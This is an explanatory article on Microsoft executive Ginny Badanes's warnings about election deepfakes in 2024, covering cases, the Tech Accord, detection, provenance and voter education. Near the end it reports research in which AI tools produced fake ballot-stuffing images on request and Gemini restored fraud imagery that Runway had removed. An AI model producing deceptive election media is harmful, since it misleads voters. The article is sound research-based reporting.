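# Ginny Badanes's warnings about AI deepfakes ahead of the 2024 elections

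## Who is Ginny Badanes, and why did the 2024 elections cause concern about AI?

Ginny Badanes is a Microsoft executive who led Democracy Forward, the company's programme for protecting elections, while dozens of countries prepared to vote in 2024. Software that could imitate a politician's face or voice had just become cheap and easy to use. In interviews, panels and posts, Badanes warned that people would use generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) to deceive voters. She also warned that too much alarm about fakes could make people unwilling to believe real evidence.

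Before joining Microsoft in 2014, Badanes was Vice-President of Political at CMDI, a political technology firm in Washington. According to Aspen Digital's *Ginny Badanes*, she advised presidential and Senate campaigns there on using data and technology in their finance and treasury operations. At Microsoft she first helped campaigns make better use of technology. In *Finding Unique Avenues to Take Democracy Forward*, a profile by the Center for International Private Enterprise, she remembers feeling shaken by the allegations of foreign interference on the eve of the 2016 US election. Microsoft soon offered her the chance to build a team devoted to protecting democratic institutions, and she "jumped at the opportunity".

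That team works with election authorities, campaigns, party committees, newsrooms, think tanks and NGOs. In *Episode 301 Deep Dive* (2025), an interview on the Australian cybersecurity podcast KBKast, Badanes described them as "highly targeted, low resource groups". A body that runs a whole country's elections may have a small staff and still attract foreign hackers. The team reviews these groups' systems on request, recommends protections, and gives them a number to call when something goes wrong, often at little or no charge. It also supports journalism and media literacy, and advises the Microsoft staff who build products such as Bing and Copilot.

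Deepfakes were a late addition to this list. In 2020 and 2022 the programme's showpiece was ElectionGuard, free software for verifying ballots, which Microsoft piloted in small elections in Wisconsin and Idaho. Badanes told the audience at the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Future of Speech Online* (2024), an annual conference on free expression, that her team had not started the conversation about deepfakes in elections but could not avoid it. She said that when her staff met with governments about other subjects, officials would immediately ask what Microsoft planned to do about deepfakes. It was a fair question because Microsoft, as she acknowledged on the same panel, both builds AI and invests in another leading AI company.

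By September 2026, Badanes was signing her posts as General Manager, Tech for Society. The role has a wider remit, which Microsoft's *Tech for Society* lists as elections, the media, human rights, community safety and justice. The election staff now belong to the Elections and Societal Resilience Team (Microsoft, 2026).

### The year of elections

People who worked on elections had several names for 2024. The Munich Security Conference wrote of a "super election year". One of Badanes's colleagues tried "Votorama", but "biggest election year in history" caught on instead. Taiwan, India, the European Union, the United Kingdom, France and the United States all voted that year.

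Estimates of how many people the 2024 elections involved vary by a factor of two, mostly because they measure different things. Badanes's team put the number at two billion. GZERO Media's *How AI threatens elections*, which introduces her interview at the Paris Peace Forum in November 2023, describes this as the number of people who would be able to vote in national elections over the following 14 months. The figure therefore refers to eligible voters and includes elections in the last weeks of 2023.

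Two billion is a better guide to the size of the 2024 electorate than four billion, though both figures were used. GZERO Media's *AI & election security*, the page for a second interview in 2024, says four billion people, "almost half the world's population", had voted or were about to. That cannot be a count of voters, because *The impact of generative AI in a global election year*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, found that the countries holding elections were home to a little over 41 per cent of humanity, or roughly 3.3 billion people including small children. A figure near four billion makes sense only as a loose count of inhabitants over a longer list of countries. Badanes gave both numbers in September 2024, when she spoke of "the 2 billion or four billion people" voting that year.

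Counts of the elections differ too. Alexandra Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, cited more than 60 elections, while Microsoft researcher Madeleine Daepp cited over 70 countries. GZERO Media's *Watch today's livestream from the Paris Peace Forum* (2023) gave 78. Part of the difference comes from the European Parliament vote, which is one election held in 27 countries.

Worry about AI was high before most of these elections took place. The Munich Security Conference noted that the World Economic Forum had ranked AI-generated misinformation and disinformation second among the risks most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024, and the conference's own polling found that fear of both AI and hostile disinformation campaigns was rising steeply. Brookings counted nearly 30,000 news articles in a year about how generative AI might affect coming elections. Actual AI fakes were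 much less common. On the social network X, users can attach corrective notes to misleading posts, and only a little over 1 per cent of the notes written that year mentioned AI. The count surely missed some fakes, but it suggests that people were alarmed more by what AI could do than by how it had been used so far.

### What had changed by 2023

Forged photographs and invented quotations are much older than AI, but by 2023 convincing ones took far less money and skill to make. A generative model learns patterns from a very large collection of examples, such as captioned pictures, and produces new material that fits those patterns when a user types a request. The results had been improving for years, and in 2022 companies released image generators such as Midjourney and DALL-E 2 to the public. The chatbot ChatGPT followed in November and had more than 100 million users two months later. A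 year on, GZERO Media's *How are emerging technologies helping to shape democracy?* listed an internet connection and "a half-decent laptop" as the requirements for fabricating video, audio and text.

Voices were especially easy to fake. A voice model needs recordings of its target, and hours of politicians' speech are publicly available. Copying a voice is also simpler than copying a moving face, as Badanes told KBKast, and the result is harder to detect.

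Written propaganda changed less visibly. A large campaign of fake accounts used to need many people, sometimes a "troll farm", and investigators could often recognise such a campaign by its bad grammar, repeated wording or stolen profile pictures. Generative AI removes much of that evidence. Daepp gave an example on *Ideas*, a Microsoft Research podcast that Badanes guest-hosted (Badanes, Daepp and Ness). A former influencer had told Daepp that fact-checkers catch people who paste the same message everywhere, so his side used AI to reword each copy, and the fact-checkers missed it. Researchers call this "AI pasta".

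Video lagged behind, and for much of 2024 the public could not yet use Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Many people assumed that AI video was out of reach. Daepp found campaigners using a cruder method, in which software picks stock footage to match a script and assembles it into a 90-second film. The result does not look like AI, because every shot is real.

### The vocabulary

A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered media that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. In Taiwan, a video falsely showed a candidate who had dropped out of the race endorsing a rival. People sometimes use the word for anything made with generative AI, but Robert Osazuwa Ness, who worked with Daepp in Taiwan and India, reserves it for deceptive cases, where someone creates "some kind of false record of events". This narrower sense is the useful one for elections. Deepfakes can also target people who aren't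 candidates. *Deepfaked Public Figures* (2024), Aspen Digital's checklist of election risks, describes a hypothetical fake recording in which a secretary of state, the official who oversees elections in most US states, seems to plot to change vote totals.

An audio deepfake is a cloned voice, used alone or spliced into real footage. Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, voters received phone calls in which a voice that sounded like Joe Biden's told them not to vote.

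Cheap fakes are made without AI, by cutting, slowing, staging or mislabeling ordinary footage. NTFEC's *Lessons from Recent Global Elections* (2024) describes a picture of a trash bin's contents that spread widely in Spain but was doctored from a photograph taken years earlier in Argentina. According to Brookings, most false images that circulated at moments of high public interest in 2023 were likewise old or out of context.

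The timing of a fake can matter as much as the technique used to make it, because some come out so close to a vote that nobody can check and answer them in time. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a recording spread in which the leader of a pro-NATO party seemed to discuss buying votes with a journalist. Fact-checkers quickly doubted it, but Slovak law imposes a 48-hour silence on media and politicians before a vote, which kept the correction from spreading widely.

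The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, once the public knows that fakes exist. In the United States, people have passed off real old clips of Donald Trump as AI-generated. During Argentina's 2023 presidential election, recordings surfaced in which Carlos Melconian, candidate Patricia Bullrich's choice for economy minister, seemed to offer government jobs in exchange for sexual favours. Bullrich suggested that they were AI-generated. Brookings found no settled answer on whether the recordings were real, and a politician in that position can benefit from the doubt either way.

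An influence operation is a covert, organised effort, often by a state, to shape opinion or cause disruption in another country. In 2024 Russian operators took real footage of a Kamala Harris rally and inserted an invented line about the attempt on Trump's life. Bloomberg's *Russia Smeared Kamala Harris With Deepfake Video, Microsoft Says* (2024) reported Microsoft's research on the wider campaign, which also used deceptive editing and posts made to look as if they came from credible organisations. The Harris clip was both an audio deepfake and part of an influence operation, but Badanes later said that most of the videos Russia put out that year contained no AI.

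### Why "defrauded"

Badanes preferred to describe the harm more plainly, as fraud. On the *Ideas* podcast, recorded after the US vote, she said the reason to worry about deepfakes in elections was that "we do not want voters to be defrauded". She argued that most people are still trying to understand AI, but they know what fraud is and don't want to suffer it in their private lives or in how they vote. She had also found that "fraud" and "deception" helped listeners separate malicious uses of AI from neutral or good ones. Judging by a GZERO Media headline, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had used the same word, so it was probably company language as much as her own.

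The distinction mattered in practice because much of the political AI content in 2024 deceived nobody. Daepp and Ness had found candidates who paid consultants to scan their bodies and record their voices for personalised calls to voters, supporters who shared flattering AI pictures of their favourite candidates, and satirists who made videos too silly to mistake for real footage. These uses would all have fallen under a warning against "AI in politics", but not under one against fraud.

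Badanes told KBKast that criminals were already using cloned voices to phone elderly people and pose as a grandchild who urgently needed money. A fake call from a president similarly uses a familiar voice to deceive the listener.

Her guests on the podcast saw the appeal of the word "defrauded," but Ness cautioned that fraud suggests a crime, while a deceptive political message may be lawful speech in the country where it appears. He also described a case that the word fits badly. An account on Douyin, the version of TikTok used inside China, had posted AI videos of Taiwanese politicians, all labelled as AI-generated. Ness asked Puma Shen, a legislator who appeared in them, whether anyone believed them. Shen said his own supporters did not, but other people might know that a clip was fake and still feel that it showed something he would do. "Defrauded" works well in a warning to voters about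 a forged phone call, but it poorly describes people who are swayed by a video they know is fake.

### Her statements, 2023 to 2026

Many of the places where Badanes spoke had a connection to her employer. GZERO Media, which interviewed her twice, produces its Global Stage series in partnership with Microsoft, and Microsoft itself published her posts and the *Ideas* podcast. Her main public statements on AI and elections are these:

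- Undated, while she was still senior director: Ipsos' *What it will take to help people trust AI for democracy*, an interview on labelling, the limits of deepfake detection and the loss of trust.
- November 2023: first GZERO interview, at the Paris Peace Forum, on generative AI and influence operations.
- 2024, month not given, before the US vote: second GZERO interview, on voters who had begun to doubt what they saw.
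- 5 July 2024: Microsoft's *Combatting AI Deepfakes*, her post on training campaigns at the two US party conventions.
- 16 September 2024: panel at the Center for Democracy & Technology, 50 days before the US vote.
- Early November 2024: Politico's *Inside Microsoft’s ‘situation room’ for Election Day*, a podcast interview on foreign interference.
- After the US vote of November 2024: the *Ideas* podcast with Daepp and Ness.
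- 2 April 2025: the KBKast interview, which looked back on 2024 and ahead to Australia's election.
- 15 September 2026: a post by Badanes on the US midterms, about helping voters find their way through election information "in the age of AI".

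## Which fakes did she warn about, and how did her assessment change?

Badanes at first worried broadly about propaganda, then more narrowly about cloned voices. Over that time she became less afraid that AI would upset a national election and spoke more about the risk that people would stop believing real evidence.

At the Paris Peace Forum in November 2023, Badanes said that generative AI had raised a lot of concerns, "particularly for information operations", also called influence operations. She was describing existing concerns and made no forecast. The stronger claim on GZERO Media's page, that AI makes the threat "more severe than ever before", is the outlet's own wording.

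She later told KBKast how AI helps such operations. One old trick is to invent a local newspaper, fill its website with real articles and slip in some false ones. AI lets foreign operators build these sites faster, write in a language they barely speak and reword real articles to get past scanning software. Iran ran sites like these in 2024. Badanes was careful about motive, since some people behind fake news sites only want the advertising money.

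By July 2024 her subject had narrowed to candidates. In her post for Microsoft, she warned that "bad actors" could use deepfakes to mislead the public about what candidates were saying. She was calmer in her second interview with GZERO Media, also from 2024. According to the outlet's summary of her view, deepfake videos and robocalls had not changed any election results so far. She thought it was good that more people knew what AI could do, but this awareness had a "downside effect" because people had begun to wonder whether they could trust what they saw.

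On 16 September she told the Center for Democracy & Technology audience that she was "less concerned" than she had been six or eight months earlier. She was comparing with the first three months of 2024, when the fake Biden call went out in New Hampshire and technology companies signed an agreement in Munich to combat deceptive AI content. Most of the year's big elections had since passed. People had used AI maliciously in some and for jokes and memes in others, but it had not drastically affected any of them.

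Badanes thought somebody might still use an audio deepfake to disrupt a small local election, where candidates and officials often didn't know how to respond. Robert Osazuwa Ness, her guest on the *Ideas* podcast later that year, added that the national media may never hear about a fake aimed at a local candidate or at poll workers.

She also feared that, in the weeks after the US vote, people might use AI to support conspiracy theories about the result. Renée DiResta, a researcher who spoke earlier at the same event, said that rumours about dead voters and rigged machines had spread widely in 2020 with little evidence, but that in 2024 somebody could fabricate the evidence, for example with a clip that seemed to show a person tampering with ballots.

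Just before the US vote, Badanes told Politico to expect "chaos and confusion" through Election Day and in the days after, as quoted in Shafaq News' *Microsoft warns of escalating cyber threats ahead of US presidential election* (2024). She was discussing foreign cyberattacks and disinformation in general, most of which did not depend on AI, so the remark was not a new warning about deepfakes in particular.

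In April 2025, Badanes told KBKast that people had entered 2024 expecting "the big AI apocalypse", with deepfakes of candidates persuading people how to vote. "In the end, that's not what we saw," she said. As far as Microsoft could tell, AI had not changed the outcome of any election. She warned that this might not last, because the technology was moving quickly. She also said that Microsoft can watch foreign operators at work but often cannot tell whether they persuaded anyone, or were even trying to. Her assessment of 2024 therefore rests on the absence of any visible effect, which is weaker evidence than a measurement would be.

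Badanes thought deepfakes were already doing harm outside election campaigns. She said that more than 90 per cent of deepfakes online depict women, and that nearly all of those are pornographic. She feared that this would discourage women from running for office. When the interviewer asked whether fewer women would now run, she said she had no data but had spoken with women in politics who were anxious about it.

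### Why audio worried her most

Most people in her field had expected fake video in 2024, but Badanes told KBKast that they mostly saw fake audio. She attributed this to recordings of politicians being plentiful, voices being relatively simple, and fake audio being hard to detect.

A fake phone call only has to sound right, while a convincing fake video also needs a face whose mouth, expression and lighting stay consistent from frame to frame, and lips that match the words. The German broadcaster DW found that audio deepfakes take less training data and computing power than video deepfakes.

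AI pictures used to be recognizable by their glassy skin, six-fingered hands or garbled lettering. Badanes pointed out that these clues no longer work, and fake voices on the telephone never had them. Michigan Public (2024) carried a report on an experiment by the US broadcaster NPR, which found that audio deepfakes are also harder to detect with software than fake images or video, so social media companies have more trouble spotting them.

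The setting may matter too. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Microsoft researchers found AI images and videos fool people most often in private chats, where viewers cannot get anyone else's opinion. A phone call gives a deceiver the same advantage, since the person who answers usually hears it alone.

These reasons explain why audio deepfakes are cheap to make and hard to expose, but neither they nor the two examples Badanes chose establish whether the fakes change anyone's vote.

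### The robocall in Biden's voice

The fake Biden call reached thousands of New Hampshire voters on 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary. CBS News' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* quotes the recording: "Your votes make a difference in November, not this Tuesday." Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make it.

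The deception involved the phone number as well as the voice. In *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks*, Starks (2024), a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, wrote that Kramer had cloned the voice with publicly available software and sent the calls from the phone number of a New Hampshire political operative. Anyone who checked the number would have found a real person in local politics.

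The false number was also the basis for the FCC's case. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024), adopted that September, imposed a $6 million penalty on Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids callers to disguise their number to defraud or cause harm. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, had already agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC first sought, according to WBUR (2024).

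In the criminal case, New Hampshire's attorney general charged Kramer with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate, according to Georgetown University's Free Speech Project. Kramer admitted he was behind the calls. He told the court he had wanted to warn the country about AI in campaigns and the lack of rules for it, and described the stunt as "my one good deed this year". Prosecutors called it an attack on the integrity of the primary. In June 2025 a Belknap County jury acquitted him on all charges, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

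Badanes told KBKast that the man responsible had been caught and, she believed, had "gone to jail for that", but she was wrong about jail. Kramer had posted bail in June 2024 and was still awaiting a verdict when the podcast aired on 2 April 2025. A jury acquitted him ten weeks later.

The mistake matters a little for her wider argument, because her colleagues thought that punishment had helped limit election deepfakes in 2024. On the *Ideas* podcast, Madeleine Daepp mentioned the penalties against Kramer and the phone company, and said that people who did this kind of work in India had told her they would avoid such fakes. Ness replied that foreign governments have much less reason to fear prosecution. The deterrent for Americans also looks weaker since the acquittal, which left Kramer with a very large fine but no conviction.

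### One false line in a real Harris speech

Kramer's recording was entirely artificial. The Russian operators who targeted Kamala Harris in September 2024 added only one cloned line to footage of her rally. It made her seem to say that Donald Trump, who had recently survived two assassination attempts, could not "even die with dignity".

Badanes told KBKast that the splice was so subtle that nobody could tell without running some analysis. The method works because nearly everything a suspicious viewer might check is real, including the crowd, the stage and the rest of the speech. It is also harder for detection software to catch, because the software works best on files that AI has generated entirely. The Microsoft researchers whose work The Record described had similarly noticed that real images edited with AI gained more traction than images made entirely by AI.

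Russian operators usually spread such clips through a process that Badanes compared to laundering. They post a video on Telegram or X, and Russian state media run a story about it. Influencers with ties to the Russian government or its media share the story, and then people with no such ties pass it on. Eventually an ordinary news site reports on the chatter, and the claim reaches readers who would never trust Russian state media.

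According to the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center's *Russia, Iran, and China continue influence campaigns in final weeks* (2024), Russian-language accounts posted the Harris clip on X and Telegram in mid-September. A correspondent for RT, the Russian state broadcaster, shared it on 23 September, and it drew tens of thousands of views on X. Badanes said people debunked it fairly quickly and she did not think anyone had believed it, but she and her colleagues saw it as "a sign of things to come".

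The same Microsoft report gives a reason to doubt that. Another Russian group had used old-fashioned methods to stage a video accusing Harris of a hit-and-run, which received millions of impressions. The spliced clip was a better forgery but was less useful to its makers. The analysts concluded that simple techniques had so far had much more impact and reach than AI.

### Cheap fakes and last-minute fakes

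In her known statements from before the US vote, Badanes did not specifically warn about cheap fakes. Daepp, not Badanes, used the term on the *Ideas* podcast, when discussing an Indian video that led to charges against five people. Badanes came close to the subject when she praised US intelligence agencies for exposing foreign videos "whether there was AI involved or not".

In April 2025, months after the election, Badanes told KBKast that most of Russia's videos had contained no AI. The old tricks still worked, she said, and the Russians had little need for new ones. She was right, but her company's analysts had published much the same finding before the election.

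Badanes also does not seem to have warned about fakes released just before a vote, and she said more about the days after one. Microsoft's best-known warning about last-minute fakes came from its president, Brad Smith, at a Senate hearing two days after her September panel. Peoples Gazette's *Microsoft warns U.S. authorities of foreign threats to undermine presidential election* (2024) reported his testimony that "the most perilous moment" would come 48 hours before the election, for which he cited Slovakia's election of the year before. Clint Watts, who runs Microsoft's threat analysis centre, also pointed to a 48-hour period in a statement quoted in MPR News' *Efforts by Russia, Iran and China to sway U.S. voters may escalate* (2024).

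### The danger of too much alarm

Her second warning, given to the Center for Democracy & Technology audience at the September panel, was that companies should be careful not to overhype deepfakes, or people would trust nothing and the liar's dividend would take over. She called this a balancing act. A campaign that has never heard of audio deepfakes won't have a plan for them, but every public warning also reminds voters that recordings can be fake.

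The worry was probably not new. In her undated interview with Ipsos, Badanes said people had lost trust in what they saw even without AI. She also thought many of them regretted being too hopeful about social media and were now making the opposite mistake with AI, which was to "over-index on the worry".

Badanes talked mostly about the risk that ordinary people would give up on telling true from false, which is a different harm from the liar's dividend. In April 2025 she told KBKast that she deliberately used the phrase "healthy skepticism" because she feared the public would assume everything online was AI. She cited Taiwan as a place where warnings seemed to have worked, and did not conclude that they always backfire. Daepp was mainly concerned about the liar's dividend. She thought its worst form lay outside election campaigns, in war crimes, where falsely calling genuine footage AI can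 keep it from being taken seriously.

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" and traced the dividend to the existence of realistic deepfakes. If they are right, educating the public about deepfakes could also help liars, which is the problem Badanes described.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, reported experiments testing whether the liar's dividend is real. They surveyed more than 15,000 American adults in five studies between 2020 and 2022. Participants either watched a video or read a text version of a real scandal involving a Republican or Democratic politician, such as an offensive comment about race or gender.

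Some participants then saw a response in which the politician called the story misleading or a deepfake, and added that nobody can know what is true with so much misinformation around. For comparison, others saw an apology, a plain denial that did not mention misinformation, or no response. The researchers asked participants whether they would support, defend or vote for the politician, whether they believed the story, and how much they trusted the media.

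In one study, falsely dismissing a text report of a scandal as misinformation helped the politician. Of those who had read about the scandal, 44 per cent said they would not support the politician, but that share fell to between 32 and 34 per cent among people who also saw the false claim. The claim worked better than apologising or staying silent, and it worked even on supporters of the opposing party.

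For video, Schiff and colleagues found no such benefit in most cases. Denials generally did not persuade people who had watched a politician say something offensive. This fits poorly with the theory, which grew out of concern about fake video. The result may be out of date, because the surveys ended in the year image generators first reached the public. The most recent study also suggested that false claims of deepfakes could become more effective as awareness of the technology grows.

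The experiments support Badanes only in part. They show that a politician can gain from a false denial, at least when the evidence is written. They did not test audio alone, which worried her most and may be the medium where a denial is hardest to disprove. They also did not compare people who had heard many warnings about deepfakes with people who had heard few, so her claim that hype increases the dividend remains plausible but unproven.

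The results are mildly reassuring about her broader fear that people will end up believing nothing. Hearing a politician falsely claim that something was fake did not reduce participants' trust in the media. However, one false denial in a survey is much less exposure than a year of headlines about deepfakes.

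## What did she want companies, campaigns and voters to do?

Badanes wanted technology companies to label and look for AI content, campaigns to plan how they would respond to a fake, and voters to ask where a clip came from before believing it. She did not think any one measure would stop deepfakes. In September 2024 she told a Center for Democracy & Technology audience that building a resilient public was probably "the most impactful thing" the companies could do together.

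### The Tech Accord

On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 technology companies announced an agreement on deceptive AI in that year's elections. Badanes said it was meant to get companies that make AI and those that distribute content to publicly acknowledge a threat and accept some responsibility for it. She guessed that many in her audience would call this "table stakes", but she thought the industry had not worked together in this way on earlier threats to election information.

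According to the text in the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), the signatories promised to take eight steps through 2024:

1. Develop technology that identifies realistic AI images or certifies where content came from, and work towards attaching machine-readable data to AI-made media.
2. Assess their AI models for the risk of misuse in elections.
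3. Try to detect deceptive AI election content on their platforms.
4. Deal appropriately with what they find, for example by labelling it, while protecting satire and political expression.
5. Share good practice with one another, and explore ways to share tools and technical signals.
6. Tell the public how they are handling the problem.
7. Keep consulting civil society groups and academics.
8. Support public education about deceptive AI content.

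The wording is loose. Companies committed to "seeking to detect" fakes, and many of the specific measures are only examples of what a company might do. The scope is also narrow, covering convincing AI audio, video and images that misrepresent candidates, election officials and other key people, or that mislead voters about when, where and how to vote. It excludes AI-written articles and models meant for research or mainly for business customers. The signatories acknowledged that cheap fakes could do similar harm but made no promises about them.

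By September the accord had 27 signatories. The Munich Security Conference lists Microsoft and its subsidiaries LinkedIn and GitHub separately. "I don't think it was the perfect agreement," Badanes said, and she doubted that so many companies with such different interests could ever produce one. The companies' products differed so much that they had struggled to write commitments that suited everyone, so each company carried out the eight steps on its own.

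The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, pointed out early on that the Munich pledges were unenforceable and included no way to measure progress. Three months after the pledges were made, CyberScoop reported that policymakers and researchers had not seen enough concrete action.

The fullest assessment is the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), published a year after the signing. Its researchers collected the companies' statements to Senator Mark Warner, their updates on the accord's website and their answers to the Center's own questions. About 85 per cent of the companies gave Warner some information, but fewer than half sent an update for the website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Center. On average, companies addressed about two-thirds of the commitments. The social network X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert"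 but did not explain what those teams did.

Microsoft was one of six companies that responded all three times, and it reported progress on several commitments. But the Brennan Center explained in an appendix that the researchers accepted every company's account of its own work. The ratings therefore measure how fully companies described their work, not whether they kept their promises or whether the accord reduced the number of fakes.

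The commitments ran only through 2024. In The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026), Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy & Technology was still urging platforms to renew them.

### Why detection was not enough

Badanes said that five or six years before the 2024 elections, many technology companies hoped to "detect bad AI with good AI". Insurance Journal (2023) reported that Microsoft had announced a detection tool for the 2020 US election.

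Such a tool is usually a classifier. Engineers train it on many real and AI-made files to detect statistical differences between them, then use it to score new files. Brad Smith told the Senate in written testimony that Microsoft had trained its own classifier on about 200,000 examples (Smith (2024), in *Securing US elections from nation-state adversaries*).

Badanes told KBKast that Microsoft had built some "pretty good detectors" but that they could not settle on their own whether a file was fake. A detector's score is a probability, such as the 85 per cent in her example. If a tool correctly judges 85 per cent of both real and fake files, and a newsroom gives it 1,000 clips of which 20 are fake, it will catch 17 fakes but also flag 147 genuine clips. About nine in ten of the clips it flags will therefore be genuine.

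Once a detector is available, a skilled engineer can study how it works and alter a deepfake until it passes. Badanes called this a kind of arms race, in which it is hard to know which side is ahead at any moment.

Her third objection concerned files that are only partly fake. After the first attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, a photograph of him with his fist raised and blood on his face spread worldwide. Somebody used AI to make the Secret Service agents around him smile, which suited a story that the government had tried to kill him. People who knew the original could see the change at once. A detector might return a mixed result because most of the picture was real, which would be accurate but would not help a voter work out whether the agents had smiled.

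She still wanted journalists to have these tools. Microsoft supported TrueMedia, a non-profit that ran files through several classifiers and returned a scorecard, and Badanes noted that newsrooms had nothing like it six months earlier. According to the Brennan Center, TrueMedia announced the end of its detector on 7 January 2025, released the technology for others to use, and shut down a week later.

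### Signing a file where it begins

Badanes put more hope in provenance, which means attaching a record of origin to a file when the file is created. The main open standard for this, C2PA, is named after the coalition that develops it, which Microsoft helped found.

A camera that supports C2PA can record who took a picture and where. It then computes a digital fingerprint of the image and signs the record with a secret key. If someone later alters the picture without updating the record, the fingerprint no longer matches, and software that checks the signature can report the mismatch. An image generator such as Microsoft's Bing Image Creator can sign its pictures the same way, with a note that AI made them. When a user uploads one of these pictures to LinkedIn, the site reads the record and displays a label.

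The label appears only if the platform reads the data. Badanes said that if Microsoft tags an image and Meta's platforms ignore the tag, the effort is "kind of for naught". She was pleased that Meta and Google had joined the coalition, but 50 days before the US vote she admitted that the system was incomplete.

The companies had also not agreed on what a label should tell people. Badanes thought a wholly AI-made picture clearly needed one, but she was less sure about a photograph edited with AI to make the sky bluer. She hoped users would eventually look for provenance as they look for the padlock beside a web address.

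Signing does more to help honest people than to stop dishonest ones. A forger can use software that adds no signature, and taking a screenshot usually removes the record. A missing signature doesn't prove that a photograph is fake, since most genuine photographs don't have one. Provenance also offers little protection against the kind of fake that worried Badanes most, because the New Hampshire voters who heard Biden's cloned voice on the phone had no file to inspect.

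But a signature can help a campaign prove that its own recording is real. Microsoft told Warner that it was piloting Content Integrity Certify, a tool campaigns could use to sign their material. Two years later Harper was still telling campaigns to "invest heavily" in provenance, which suggests that few used it routinely.

By then voters had begun asking chatbots such questions. For *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed 2026), Abdiaziz Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center tested several AI tools between February and August 2026. Every tool they asked for deceptive election media produced convincing fakes, including a picture of a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box. When the researchers showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic, most chatbots got it wrong, even about images they had generated themselves.

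In another test, the video generator Runway replaced the ballots in a requested scene with ordinary mail, which removed the suggestion of fraud. The researchers uploaded that image to Google's Gemini and asked it to put the ballots back, and it did.

These failures show that a voter who asks a chatbot about a suspicious picture may get a confident wrong answer, but not that classifiers or C2PA had failed, since a chatbot is not a purpose-built detector. California has tried to address this problem by law. Compliance Week reported that, since 2 August 2026, large AI developers have had to put machine-readable disclosures in AI-made media and offer the public a detection tool. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* examined 13 companies, including Microsoft, and concluded that the tools needed work and that some companies had not released one. When Ahmed's team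 repeated its recognition test after the law took effect, the chatbots still failed.

### Training campaigns

Badanes wanted every campaign to have an action plan before a deepfake of its candidate appeared. Her team taught this to parties, candidates and officials around the world, and at both US party conventions. By mid-September 2024 Microsoft had held more than 150 sessions in 23 countries for over 4,700 people, according to Smith.

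Microsoft also set up a web page where candidates could report deepfakes of themselves at any hour. Badanes said that staff would analyse the file, give the campaign some feedback and act if it broke the rules on one of Microsoft's own platforms. The form was less useful against deepfakes posted elsewhere. Russian operators doctored a Kamala Harris speech and spread it on X and Telegram, where Microsoft could not remove it.

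The form was also poorly suited to the small local races she worried about. Smith described it as a service for candidates in national or federal elections. Badanes described it as open to any campaign or election official, but conceded that many local candidates would not know it existed. She feared the companies had not publicised such help as widely as they could.

### "Check. Recheck. Vote."

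For voters, Microsoft ran a public awareness campaign called "Check. Recheck. Vote." in Europe and then in the United States. It encouraged people to find trusted sources, look for signs of where content came from and pause before sharing. People could also take a quiz in which they guessed which images were real.

Smith testified that Microsoft's campaigns outside the United States had reached more than 350 million people and produced almost three million "engagements", a term that usually covers clicks, likes and shares. That is fewer than one engagement for every 100 people reached. The newly launched US campaign had reached six million people, with 30,000 engagements. These figures measure how widely Microsoft advertised, but not whether anyone became better at spotting a fake.

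Badanes gave KBKast the same advice, describing it as a habit of "healthy skepticism". She said people should stop when something online seems wrong or fits their beliefs a little too well, and ask whether they trust the source, where the item first appeared and whether somebody could have altered it. She compared this to how people learned to distrust phishing emails after years of training at work.

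### Did warnings protect Taiwan?

Her main evidence that such advice works came from Taiwan, which voted in January 2024. The government had broadcast public warnings, and civil society groups had told people to expect manipulation. "From what we can tell, it does seem to have worked," Badanes said. When a deepfake showed a candidate who had left the race endorsing a rival, she said, most people did not believe it, even though such fakes could be technically good.

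She based this on what her team heard from Taiwan's government, NGOs and members of the public. The officials and NGOs were judging their own warnings, and nobody appears to have compared voters who received the warnings with voters who did not. Badanes also said the endorsement had struck people as odd because the two politicians were an unlikely match, so many might have doubted it without any warning. Disbelief isn't complete protection either, since the legislator Puma Shen thought people could know a clip was fake and still let it affect their view of him.

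Microsoft's own training cannot explain the result, because it came after the vote. In her July 2024 post for Microsoft, Badanes wrote that the company worked with campaigns in Taiwan in February.

It is also unclear whether Taiwan's approach would work in a country where people distrust whoever gives the warning. Roy Austin, who led Meta's civil rights team and was on the September panel with Badanes, said that when Meta puts a warning screen over a false post, half the population takes it as a sign that somebody is hiding the truth. He gave no data for "half", but if he is even partly right, a warning can make a fake more attractive to the people most inclined to believe it. Taiwan's experience is encouraging, but it is weak support for running the same campaign elsewhere.

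### Selling AI while warning about it

Microsoft was teaching campaigns to use AI as well as to guard against it. Its *Navigating campaigns in the era of AI* offers political staff free training, including lessons on Copilot, the company's AI assistant. It includes both the question "Can AI help me be more productive?" and the question "How do I protect against deepfakes?"

A campaign can consistently use Copilot to draft emails while preparing for a cloned voice. But Microsoft has a commercial interest in how campaigns weigh the benefits against the risks, and its election training brought it into contact with possible customers. Badanes acknowledged the tension when she described the industry's struggle to build safeguards while the technology kept changing, adding that Microsoft was "probably contributing" to the change.

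She defended a restriction on Copilot that made the product less useful. Its earlier version, Bing Chat, combined an OpenAI model with a search index. Colleagues had assured her that "grounding" answers in retrieved web pages would prevent false results. Windows Central's *Microsoft flags deceptive strategies and AI generated disinformation from China* recounted that researchers nevertheless found a pattern of false answers about the US election and about voting in Germany and Switzerland.

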